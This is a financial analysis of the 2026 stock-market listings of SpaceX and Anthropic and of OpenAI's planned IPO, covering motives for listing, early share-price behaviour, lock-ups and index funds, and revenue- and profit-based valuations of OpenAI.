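A listed company can buy other companies with its own shares, and daily trading shows the sellers what those shares are worth. In October 2025, sources told Reuters that one benefit of an OpenAI IPO would be larger acquisitions of this kind.

SpaceX is the best example. Before listing, it obtained an option to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, with SpaceX shares at a price based on a $60 billion valuation of Cursor. If SpaceX ended the agreement, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in termination and service fees. Few sellers would accept $60 billion in shares they couldn't easily sell, so the approaching IPO must have made the offer more attractive.

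But SpaceX had also bought xAI entirely with shares while SpaceX was still private. In 2025, OpenAI likewise bought io, the device company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, largely with its own shares. Sellers accept private shares if they believe in the company and expect to be able to sell later. A listing widens the choice of targets and probably improves the terms, but OpenAI has no known purchase that depends on one. Nothing in Anthropic's offering points to a big acquisition either. For these two companies, easier acquisitions alone would hardly seem to justify an IPO.

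### Selling while prices are high

Economists have long suspected that companies go public when investors will overpay for their shares. No executive would give this as a reason, and doing so would carry legal risk. The closest Anthropic (2026) came was the standard remark in its June announcement that the offering would depend on market conditions.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The National's *SpaceX seeks $75bn in record IPO to fund AI and future launches* (2026) reports that SpaceX sought a valuation of about $1.8 trillion, which was 96 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic listed just as its growth was slowing. OpenAI reportedly chose to wait for a $1 trillion valuation when it could have listed sooner at a lower one.

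However, a company's owners gain little from selling overpriced shares when the company sells so few of them. Suppose a company is worth $750 but investors value it at $1,000, and it sells $60 of new shares. The buyers own 60 ÷ 1,060 = 5.7% of a company that is now worth $810, including their money, so their stake is worth $46. The original owners have gained $14, or less than 2% of what they started with. An owner who was sure the shares were this overpriced would want to sell far more than 6%.

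(One reply is that nobody could sell much more at once without pushing the price down. That is true, and it means that the small size of the offerings cannot rule the motive out.)

Anthropic's timing also fits the theory badly. A company trying to sell before investors noticed a slowdown would have finished before its third-quarter results were ready. When Anthropic left those results out of its October filing, some people accused it of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the required standard, and he expected them in the next amendment. They appeared a week later, before Anthropic took orders for the shares. Anthropic had also begun the process in June, when it was growing much faster. By the time it finished, investors were nervous about AI.

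High prices explain when companies are willing to list much better than they explain why companies want to. They help explain why OpenAI missed its 2026 date, but OpenAI first discussed an IPO when its private valuation was $500 billion, half of what it now wants.

### A race to the same investors

Three American companies filed IPO papers within three weeks. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and OpenAI followed on 8 June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic's filing as a possible move ahead of OpenAI, and the title of Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the same explanation. The companies had reason to hurry, because no company had ever gone public on a US exchange at more than $1 trillion and three might now do so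 in one year (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

SpaceX sought to raise $75 billion, Anthropic offered about $59 billion of new shares, and Reuters' sources had expected OpenAI to raise at least $60 billion. The total, about $194 billion, is more than six times the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in what had been the largest IPO. Investors can sell other shares to make room, but a fund that limits its holdings in AI companies may have little left for the third offering. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* raised the question of how the market would absorb so many large offerings at once.

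The best evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public is that Anthropic did not need the money. It had raised $65 billion privately only days before it submitted its draft IPO filing, so it could have waited a year and must have seen some value in listing early. OpenAI executives were reportedly worried in January that Anthropic would list first.

But the three companies may have filed at about the same time without racing each other. They faced the same investors, the same rising AI valuations and similar computing costs, any of which could have brought their plans forward. Listing early is also risky, because the first company to list doesn't yet know what the public will pay. SpaceX's shares fell soon after its IPO in June, and OpenAI's advisers cited the drop as a reason to wait.

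The race explains Anthropic's haste fairly well, and perhaps why OpenAI submitted its draft one week after Anthropic. It doesn't explain OpenAI's decisions from late June onward, when the company let Anthropic go ahead and held out for the price it wanted.

### More computing than private investors will fund

The most common explanation is that AI has become too expensive for private investors to fund. Altman gave a version of it in October 2025, when he said OpenAI would probably go public because it needed capital. *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) described Anthropic as seeking money for the AI buildout.

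Among frontier AI developers, SpaceX seems to have had the clearest need for cash. It was depleting its reserves, already had large debts, and spent most of its investment budget on AI. At the early 2026 rate, $75 billion would cover more than two years of capital spending in its AI segment.

Anthropic's decision to list is harder to explain, because it did not need the money to pay its current bills. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. At the end of September, its cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion. If it had suddenly lost half its revenue and its costs had stayed at the third-quarter level, that would have lasted about four years.

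The $146.6 billion is only 16% of what Anthropic has promised to pay, and the company presumably expects sales to cover most of the rest. But its suppliers are committing to build data centers that will take many years to pay off, and they take less risk if their customer has a large reserve and a way to raise more. The IPO money is probably a reserve that lets Anthropic sign long contracts, which are cheaper than the short-term capacity that pushed it into a loss.

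OpenAI's March funding round is the main evidence against the idea that AI developers turned to public markets because private money had run out. Private investors promised OpenAI $122 billion, far more than SpaceX sought in the largest IPO in history. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May. All three companies were preparing to list during the first half of 2026.

One explanation is that companies prepare to go public before they need the money. An IPO takes months, and investors demand better terms from a company that is short of cash. OpenAI's forecast cash burn through 2030 exceeds its cash by $131 billion, so it could see in June that it would need more money even after another round the size of March's. This explanation is reasonable but hard to refute, because it would fit a company with plenty of cash as well as one with none.

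Nearly all the money OpenAI raised in March came from two of its suppliers and SoftBank, which was borrowing heavily. These three investors can finance one enormous round, but OpenAI cannot count on them to finance more. Public markets have many more investors, and a listed company can raise money from them repeatedly. Google, for example, was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout at the time of Anthropic's draft, according to Axios, although it is already one of the most profitable companies in the world.

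The first real evidence for this argument came in the autumn, when private investors had become much harder to persuade. Even after lowering its price, OpenAI had collected about $11 billion by December, less than a tenth of the March total.

Private investors had not necessarily run out of money. The price was still almost 50% higher than in March, and OpenAI might well have filled the round at $852 billion. An IPO would also answer the complaint that OpenAI disclosed too little, whether or not private funds were scarce. The competition from Anthropic's listed shares suggests that the race and the cost of computing together push developers to list, because each one that does makes it harder for those still private to raise money.

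OpenAI submitted its draft months before the autumn, so the events of the autumn cannot explain why it began preparing an IPO, but they do make a listing in 2027 more likely. OpenAI has enough cash to get through 2027 without listing, but it would then have to go back to the same private investors in 2028, with less cash and probably a larger computing bill.

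## How the stock market priced the newly listed AI developers

When OpenAI's advisers warned in June 2026 that the public might not accept a $1 trillion valuation, they had about two weeks of SpaceX share prices to compare with. By early December, investors had six months of SpaceX prices and two weeks of Anthropic's. Both companies had sold shares at valuations well above $1 trillion.

(Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January, but their IPOs are a poor guide to demand on this scale. Together they raised at most $1.4 billion, and Anthropic's IPO was more than sixty times as large.)

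### SpaceX's shares soared, then returned to the offer price

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each in June. They closed their first day at $160.95 and traded as high as $225.64 within a few sessions, Rolfes reports. The price then dropped by a third in about a week. It touched $147.11 just after the market opened on 23 June and recovered a little the same day (Combs, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*).

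SpaceX's fall from that peak worried OpenAI's advisers. On 25 June, when the press reported their advice, SpaceX closed near $153, still 13% above its IPO price. The public had therefore been willing to pay more than the IPO price, but it was unclear how long buyers would hold the stock. Rolfes argued that an offering as large as OpenAI's is limited by whether small investors keep their shares after the initial excitement passes, which advisers cannot predict.

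His view gained some support on 15 July, when the shares slipped below their IPO price of $135 for the first time, as The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) reported. Analysts blamed profit-taking and second thoughts about the valuation. SpaceX had also borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds in June, and investors were nervous about debt-funded AI spending. Most insiders were still under lock-up, so the sellers must mainly have been investors who had bought in the IPO or afterwards.

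SpaceX shares closed at $132.01 on 4 December, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026). An investor who bought at the IPO price of $135 and held for six months was down 2%, so the banks' estimate was fairly accurate. One who bought at the peak was down 41%. SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion, almost 85 times Carter's estimate of its yearly profit after tax, so investors were still paying a high price for future growth. This is only indirect evidence about demand for OpenAI's shares, because SpaceX's shareholders also own a rocket company and a profitable satellite business.

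### Anthropic raised its price in a falling market

AI shares fell hard in the autumn. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centers. The following week Nvidia's chief executive resigned. The Nasdaq lost about 4% between his departure and the eve of Anthropic's IPO, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

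Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it sold 980 million at $83, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The price was 12% above the middle of the planned range, and the number of shares was 19% higher than planned. The offering grew from about $61 billion to $81.3 billion, the total given in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Including the over-allotment shares, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

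A company and its banks choose the price range and can set it low, so pricing above it is weak evidence of strong demand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes an earlier expectation that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion. The offer price implied about $1.5 trillion, and the autumn sell-off may well explain the difference. Even so, the offer valued Anthropic far above the $965 billion of its private round in May.

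Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the IPO price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The buyers sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they have their own reasons to invest, as Amazon did at OpenAI. The public sale is therefore better evidence of what an ordinary investor would pay.

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). A fifth of the basic offering is about $16 billion, more than five times what individuals put into OpenAI's March round. In June, OpenAI's advisers had doubted that small investors would buy at such prices, but Anthropic's IPO makes that doubt harder to defend.

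Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its offer price but at $1.3 trillion after its shares had risen 17%, according to Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 18 billion shares for the first and 13.4 billion for the second. The larger count is probably fully diluted, meaning it includes the shares Anthropic would have to issue if staff used their options and other investors converted their rights. On that count, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day.

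Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They stayed near that level while the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3%. By 24 November they had fallen to about $82, but on 1 December they traded above $110.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
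| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Raised in the IPO, with over-allotment | More than $85 billion | $93.5 billion |
| First close | $160.95 (up 19%) | $97.17 (up 17%) |
| Early high | $225.64 (up 67%) | $111.50 (up 34%) |
| Early December | $132.01 (down 2%) | Above $110 (up at least 33%) |

The swing in Anthropic's share price from $82 to $110 changed its fully diluted valuation by about $500 billion in a week, half the valuation OpenAI hopes for. Two weeks of prices show that investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, but the prices vary far too much to determine how much more.

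### Few shares at first, many later

SpaceX and Anthropic each sold only a small stake. Deccan Chronicle's *Shares of SpaceX Fall Below Price of Wall Street Debut* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised more than $85 billion. At $135 a share, that is about 630 million shares, or roughly 5% of the company. Anthropic sold about 6% of its fully diluted shares. At SpaceX's peak in June, trading in about 5% of its shares valued the whole company at more than $2.6 trillion.

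SpaceX's lock-up ends in stages so that insiders cannot all sell at once. In October, 1.3 billion shares became free to trade on a single day, twice as many as the company had sold in its IPO. About 197 million shares changed hands and the price fell by around 9%, Carter reports, even though SpaceX had just announced its first quarterly profit as a listed company. The good results suggest that the new supply caused the fall, but investors may also have hoped for even better results, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using one day's price.

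The next lock-up release, due on 8 December, covers up to 797.6 million shares, worth about $105 billion at the latest price and equal to more than eight days of normal trading. It is this large partly because the shares did badly in the summer. If they had closed at $175.50 or more, at least 30% above the $135 offer price, on five of the ten trading days up to 6 August, only 328.4 million would have been left to release in December. They closed below the offer price on all ten days. A further 7.8 billion shares, including all of Musk's, stay locked up into 2027.

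These figures are upper limits on what insiders might sell. Musk, for one, would give up some control of SpaceX if he sold much of his stake.

Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Its seven founders also sold shares in the IPO. Each planned to sell about $250 million worth, according to ABC News, which accounts for nearly all the shares that existing owners sold in the offering.

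Anthropic's banks had used their whole over-allotment option by 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026). If they had waited, they could have bought the 147 million shares on the exchange for slightly less than the offer price when the stock dipped to $82 a few days later. Those purchases would have added about $12 billion of demand when the shares were weakest.

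### Funds that have to buy

An index fund holds shares of every company in a published index, such as the Nasdaq-100, in set proportions. When a company joins the index, the fund must buy its shares whatever the price. Newly listed companies used to wait a long time to join a major index. In May 2026 Nasdaq introduced "fast entry" to the Nasdaq-100 for some large IPOs, and some other exchanges changed their rules in the following weeks, ABC News reports. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 within about a month of listing.

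How much index funds must buy depends on how the index measures a company's size. Suppose a company has 100 shares, only six of which are free to trade, and index funds need to own 10% of every company in the index. If the index counts all 100 shares, the funds need ten, but only six are on the market, so the price could rise enormously. If the index counts only the tradable shares, the funds need less than one.

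Critics of fast entry object that savers will own these companies without choosing to, since many American retirement accounts hold index funds. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Anthropic's chief executive that the company's IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Supporters can reply that an index is supposed to reflect the market, and does so poorly if it leaves out a company worth $1.5 trillion.

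Index funds probably affect the share price less than one might expect. Their purchases are predictable, so other traders buy first and sell to the funds on the day they buy. By 15 July, SpaceX's shares had fallen about 13% since joining the Nasdaq-100. Anthropic's shares rose from $82 to $110 around the time it joined a large-company index, which is consistent with funds pushing the price up, but the two companies together show no consistent effect. If index funds did cause Anthropic's rise, the effect may fade, because a fund that already holds enough shares doesn't need to keep buying.

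Funds that track the S&P 500 have not yet had to buy shares in the newly listed AI developers. ABC News reports that the index's eligibility requirements make Anthropic unlikely to join before late 2027. A similar wait would keep OpenAI out until 2028, so its IPO would depend mainly on investors who choose to buy its shares.

### How much new stock can investors absorb?

US IPOs raised about $45 billion in 2025, according to Rolfes. He warned in July 2026 that upcoming giant listings would bring well over $150 billion of new shares, several times the 2025 total. SpaceX and Anthropic alone raised almost $180 billion that year, or about $205 billion including Anthropic's private sale.

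The 2025 total reflects how many shares companies chose to sell, and no company the size of SpaceX was selling that year, so it is not a good measure of capacity.

About 94 million SpaceX shares, worth some $12 billion, change hands on an average day, so OpenAI's $60 billion IPO would equal five days of SpaceX trading. This comparison understates how hard the IPO would be for the market to absorb. Most trading passes money from one investor to another, who can spend it on shares again, while an IPO moves the money to the company, which spends it on chips and salaries.

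To buy into an IPO, investors must use new savings or sell something else. The market can easily absorb OpenAI's shares if investors mostly sell bonds or shares in banks and oil companies. But if they mostly sell other AI shares, each giant listing lowers the prices investors will use to value the next one.

### What SoftBank's fall in June can show

SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, so its shares are the closest thing to a public market price for OpenAI. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo on 26 June, a day after the first reports that OpenAI was leaning toward a 2027 listing. Rolfes treats the fall as a measure of how much investors had valued a 2026 listing.

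Estimating how much of SoftBank's fall the news caused requires subtracting the effect of the wider market. The Nikkei 225, the main Japanese index, lost 4.2% the same day, according to *OpenAI推迟IPO重创软银* (杨, 2026). Subtracting that leaves about 9 percentage points. But if SoftBank normally moves twice as far as the Nikkei, the market would account for 8.4 points and the news for fewer than five.

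SoftBank's shares also fall this far fairly often. They dropped 11% on 4 June, before anyone reported a delay. They fell by up to 13% on 14 September in a general sell-off of AI shares, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026). On 20 November they lost as much as 16.58%, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). That was the morning after Anthropic's successful first day of trading, which was, if anything, good news for an OpenAI IPO.

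The news probably hurt SoftBank, since it was the worst performer in the Nikkei on 26 June. But its shares could have fallen even if shareholders thought no less of OpenAI. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, said an OpenAI listing would put a public price on one of SoftBank's largest assets. This could narrow the discount at which SoftBank trades below the value of what it owns, and a delay weakens that hope. SoftBank also had to repay a $40 billion debt by March 2027, and shares in a listed company are easier to sell or borrow against.

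Hopes of an early listing had pushed up SoftBank's shares in the preceding months, according to Prokerala's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026), so part of the drop reversed those gains. The drop is decent evidence that investors had expected a listing in 2026, but weak evidence of what they thought OpenAI was worth.

### Did Anthropic prove the demand or use it up?

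In the week of Anthropic's IPO, Altman told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, Stan reports. The offering supports his claim. Although the market was falling, investors bought more shares than Anthropic had first offered, and at a higher price. Anthropic's business resembles OpenAI's, and its valuation was 50% higher than the $1 trillion OpenAI wants. But Altman was trying to sell shares himself at the time, and OpenAI had received only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking.

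That shortfall suggests that SpaceX and Anthropic may have already taken much of the money OpenAI was counting on. SpaceX's shares lost 12% in the 30 days to 27 November, which included Anthropic's IPO, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). Some investors may have sold SpaceX to buy Anthropic. But 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, so SpaceX's fall could easily be part of the general sell-off.

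Anthropic traded above $110 on 1 December, the day the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's round was still short. Investors who had run out of money for AI should have been reluctant to pay a high price for any AI developer, so the simplest explanation is that they still had money but preferred Anthropic at these prices. In that case, waiting for investors to have more money would not help OpenAI, which would need better results, fuller disclosure or a lower price.

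Several events in the coming months should help to separate these explanations:

- **SpaceX's lock-up release on 8 December.** If up to $105 billion of shares can come free without a large fall in the price, investors still have room for more AI shares.
- **The end of OpenAI's private round.** If investors refuse at $1.25 trillion but buy at $1 trillion, the obstacle was the price. If they hold back even at a much lower price, they are either short of money or doubtful about OpenAI itself.
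- **Rivals' shares during OpenAI's roadshow.** If Anthropic and SpaceX fall more than other technology companies, funds are probably selling them to make room. If they hold steady while OpenAI struggles to fill its order book, the problem is OpenAI.

The risk that other share sales will use up investors' demand is greater for 2027 than it was for 2026, because OpenAI would be competing for buyers with insiders at SpaceX and Anthropic as well as with the companies themselves. SpaceX's remaining locked shares are worth about $1 trillion. The Information reported in August that Anthropic was considering lock-ups longer than 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. If Anthropic settled on the usual 180 days, its main lock-up will end in mid-May, within the period when OpenAI now hopes to list. In that case, an OpenAI IPO in April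 would come before most of Anthropic's insiders could sell, and one in June would come just after.

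## What a $1 trillion valuation assumes

Anthropic's listing gave investors a market price for a business much like OpenAI's, and leaked figures about OpenAI are enough for a rough valuation. Investors commonly value a company by applying the price the market pays for each dollar of a similar company's revenue, or by estimating its future profits and working out what those are worth today. Either method can value OpenAI above or below $1 trillion, depending on assumptions that outsiders can't yet check, but both help show what a buyer at that price has to believe.

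### Pricing OpenAI like Anthropic

Anthropic's offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and OpenAI's was $10 billion.

- Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate: $17 billion × 4 = $68 billion
- Anthropic's revenue multiple: $1,500 billion ÷ $68 billion = 22.1
- OpenAI's revenue at a yearly rate: $10 billion × 4 = $40 billion
- OpenAI at Anthropic's multiple: $40 billion × 22.1 = $882 billion

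This puts OpenAI at about $0.88 trillion. But Anthropic's revenue is gross and OpenAI's is partly net, so the calculation applies a price per gross dollar to dollars that are partly net. In July, Rolfes took 30% off Anthropic's revenue to approximate a net figure. The same deduction now gives:

- Anthropic's net revenue: $68 billion × 0.7 = $47.6 billion
- Anthropic's net multiple: $1,500 billion ÷ $47.6 billion = 31.5
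- OpenAI at that multiple: $40 billion × 31.5 = $1,260 billion

Changing only the accounting basis adds about $380 billion to OpenAI's implied valuation, taking it above $1 trillion. A deduction of just 12% would put it at $1 trillion.

The 30% deduction is probably too big. Anthropic reportedly pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and 47% of Anthropic's revenue depends on Amazon and Google, according to a headline alongside 董 (2026), *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*. If 47% is the share sold through partners, the deduction should be 7.5% (16% of 47%), and OpenAI's valuation would be about $0.95 trillion.

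Someone selling OpenAI shares would prefer the opposite conversion, which applies Anthropic's gross method to OpenAI's revenue. Investors who did this got annualized revenue of $70 billion instead of $50 billion, which is 40% more. Adding 40% to OpenAI's quarterly revenue and using Anthropic's gross multiple gives a valuation of $1.24 trillion. But this counts money that OpenAI's partners keep, so the net comparison is better, though still approximate. 董 relays a Bloomberg report that investors tried to put the two companies on the same basis and concluded that they didn't have enough information.

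OpenAI's implied valuation also depends on the date of the Anthropic share price. On the net basis, the price of about $82 on 24 November implies $0.94 trillion, and the price of $110 a week later implies $1.26 trillion.

(Anthropic's $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted figure. Private valuations usually are too, so the comparison with OpenAI is fair in that respect.)

A bigger problem is that the method assumes a dollar of OpenAI's revenue is worth as much as a dollar of Anthropic's. Both companies' revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter, which supports the assumption, but little else does. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, though it warns that accounting differences limit the comparison. Anthropic also had 55% of companies' spending on access to language models through programming interfaces, nearly twice OpenAI's share. OpenAI buys more of its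 chips and servers directly, while Anthropic rents, so OpenAI's growth requires more capital. OpenAI still leads among consumers, though.

An investor who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that the companies' valuations should differ by more than 20%, according to 财联社's *专家警示：AI龙头明年迎来“现实检验”，OpenAI万亿上市难度很大！* (2026). That objection applies to the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking from private investors, which is only 17% below Anthropic's $1.5 trillion, but not to a $1 trillion valuation, which is 33% below.

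### PitchBook's July analysis and what has changed since

In July, Rolfes calculated the annualized revenue OpenAI would need to justify a $1 trillion valuation. It would need $29 billion at its own private valuation multiple of 34.1 times revenue, $49 billion at Anthropic's multiple of 20.5, and $67 billion at a multiple of 15, which he considered normal for a mature platform. He started from annualized revenue of about $25 billion, an old figure even then; the research firm Sacra puts it at $40 billion for July. He concluded that $1 trillion in 2027 was achievable on the company's own plan but that no one could prove it from what OpenAI had disclosed.

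He also multiplied the gap between the two companies' multiples, 13.6, by $25 billion of revenue, which gave about $340 billion, or 40% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. He thought most of this came from the difference between gross and net accounting.

Most of his inputs are now out of date:

| Input | Rolfes's July analysis | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $25 billion | About $50 billion |
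| OpenAI's private valuation | $852 billion | $1.25 trillion, round still open |
| OpenAI's multiple of annualized revenue | 34.1 | 25 |
| Anthropic's valuation | $965 billion, private | $1.5 trillion, at the IPO |
| OpenAI's revenue target for 2030 | More than $280 billion | $350 billion |
| Forecast cash burn, 2026 | $27 billion | $45 billion |
| Forecast cash burn, 2027 | $63 billion | $40 billion |

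OpenAI reached $49 billion in annualized revenue in about three months. Rolfes had allowed 12 to 18 months, but OpenAI was closer to that figure in July than he assumed. At 20.5 times its current annualized revenue of $50 billion, the company would be worth $1.03 trillion, so it now passes his middle test. It fails his hardest test, because at 15 times revenue it would be worth $750 billion. Rolfes's doubt about disclosure still applies, since OpenAI's S-1 remains confidential and part of its annualized revenue is a forecast.

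Investors pay a high multiple for growth, but OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow in October or November. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had expected to reach $70 billion by year-end. It would now need a 40% jump in December to get there. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its internal projections.

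PitchBook also scores the quality of AI businesses out of 10, based on quality of revenue, capital efficiency, durability of competitive advantages, governance and independence in computing. In June, PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) gave OpenAI 4.8 and argued that its price no longer reflected the quality of its business. By July, OpenAI's score was 4.53 and Anthropic's was 8.20. Dividing each company's valuation by its score gives $188 billion per point for OpenAI and $118 billion for Anthropic. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers* took its headline from this research.

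The scores may well be right about which business is better, but the price per point is a poor guide to whether OpenAI is too expensive. It makes any very large company look expensive, because the score can't exceed 10 however much revenue grows. The data software company Databricks scored 8.81 and cost $15 billion per point, so by this measure Anthropic was overpriced almost eightfold.

### The revenue target for 2030

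In February OpenAI expected more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, split almost equally between consumers and businesses, according to Babu and Rooprai, who cite CNBC. By September the figure was $350 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report on a company presentation. (The February target is easy to confuse with the $278 billion of cash that OpenAI expects to burn by 2030, which is a separate forecast.)

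The growth that these targets require depends a lot on the starting point:

| Starting point | Yearly growth to reach $280 billion | Yearly growth to reach $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue, $13.1 billion | 84% | 93% |
| Expected 2026 revenue, $35 billion | 68% | 78% |
| Annualized revenue in late 2026, $50 billion | 54% | 63% |

The last row slightly understates the growth required. It compares the revenue rate at one point in late 2026 with a full year's revenue, and a growing company reaches its average rate for a year around the middle of that year. OpenAI would therefore have about 3.6 years to grow instead of four, which raises the required growth rates to 61% and 72%.

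How fast OpenAI must grow to reach $280 billion in revenue by 2030 depends largely on 2027. If revenue triples to $105 billion that year, as OpenAI forecasts, it must then grow 39% a year for three years. If revenue doubles to $70 billion instead, the required rate rises to 59%.

Skeptics have been wrong about OpenAI's revenue before. In April 2025, the company was projecting $129 billion for 2029. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called this "fantasy" because revenue would have to more than double every year for five years. Revenue more than tripled in 2025 and should more than double in 2026. OpenAI would now need to grow by 54% a year to reach $129 billion in 2029, and its current plan comes close to that amount in 2027. This is a decent reason not to dismiss the newer target merely because it is large. But this covers only two of the five years,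 and being able to add $20 billion of yearly revenue doesn't mean OpenAI can add $100 billion.

### Working back from profits in 2030

Revenue has value to shareholders only if some of it eventually becomes profit. The second method therefore starts with OpenAI's profit in 2030. The revenue in this calculation is OpenAI's own February target, and every other assumption is illustrative:

- OpenAI keeps 25% of its revenue as profit after tax.
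- Investors in 2030 pay 25 times yearly earnings for the company, a price that assumes it is still growing well.
- Investors today want a return of 12% a year for the risk.
- New shares issued between now and 2030 end up as 15% of the company.

OpenAI has to raise about $131 billion more to cover its forecast cash burn through 2030. Raising that much at a valuation of $1 trillion or slightly more would mean selling about 12% of the company. Issuing shares to staff at the third-quarter rate would dilute shareholders by roughly another 1% a year. Today's shareholders would then own about 85% of OpenAI in 2030.

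The calculation has four steps:

- Profit in 2030: $280 billion × 25% = $70 billion
- Value of the company in 2030: $70 billion × 25 = $1,750 billion
- Value today: $1,750 billion ÷ 1.12⁴ = $1,112 billion
- Value of the shares that exist today: $1,112 billion × 85% = $945 billion

The same steps with other revenues and margins give very different results:

| Revenue in 2030 | Profit margin | Profit in 2030 | Value today | Value of today's shares |
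|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280 billion | 25% | $70 billion | $1,112 billion | $945 billion |
| $280 billion | 15% | $42 billion | $667 billion | $567 billion |
| $140 billion | 25% | $35 billion | $556 billion | $473 billion |
| $350 billion | 25% | $88 billion | $1,390 billion | $1,182 billion |
| $350 billion | 15% | $53 billion | $834 billion | $709 billion |

The row with half the revenue is probably still too optimistic, because a company that missed its target by that much would burn more cash and sell new shares at lower prices. Today's shareholders would then own less than 85% of it.

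On these assumptions, a $1 trillion valuation requires a profit of about $74 billion in 2030. That is a margin of 26% on the February revenue target, or 21% on the September one. A buyer at $1 trillion would earn about 10% a year in the first row, but would lose about 3% a year with a 15% margin.

The assumed return matters less than the margin. If investors accepted 10% a year instead of 12%, the figure in the first row would rise from $945 billion to $1,016 billion, enough to cross $1 trillion. Cutting the margin to 15% has more than five times the effect.

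OpenAI's plans also seem to imply a margin below 25% in 2030. Rolfes estimated in July that the company would not break even, with training costs included, until about 2030. OpenAI expects computing to cost slightly more than its total revenue through 2030, so it is unlikely to earn $70 billion in that final year. The 25% is better understood as what OpenAI might earn once its growth slows and it no longer has to build so far ahead of demand.

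A delay in profits would lower the value, but not necessarily by much. If the $70 billion arrived in 2032 instead of 2030, the value in the first row would fall to about $753 billion. If OpenAI kept growing in the meantime and earned $88 billion in 2032, the extra profit would make up for the delay, but not for the effect of any further shares it had to sell.

A single contract can change OpenAI's margin substantially. The company pays Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, but a cap introduced in April limits these payments to $38 billion. Without the cap, a fifth of $280 billion would be $56 billion, most of the profit in the first row. PitchBook estimates that the cap saves OpenAI between $70 billion and $97 billion, according to Morningstar. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) lists Microsoft's share among the company's structural problems, but arguments that deduct a fifth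 of revenue every year are now out of date.

### What outside valuations assume

The most detailed independent valuation of a frontier AI developer is of Anthropic, because Anthropic has published its accounts. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his valuation models, put the company at $1.48 trillion on 28 October 2026, three weeks before its IPO. His main assumptions appear in 智通财经's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026):

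- Revenue approaches $1 trillion by 2036.
- The operating margin reaches 27.5%.
- Each dollar invested in the business adds $3 of yearly revenue.
- Investors require a return of 9.74% a year.

Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue was $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. If value is roughly proportional to revenue, that implies a valuation for Anthropic of about $300 billion to $2.2 trillion. He compared valuing the company from its prospectus to deciding how much to save for a child's college after seeing a kindergarten report card.

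In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) acknowledges that five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, that companies might cut AI spending in a recession, and that growth slowed in the third quarter partly because OpenAI gained market share. That gain supports a higher price for OpenAI.

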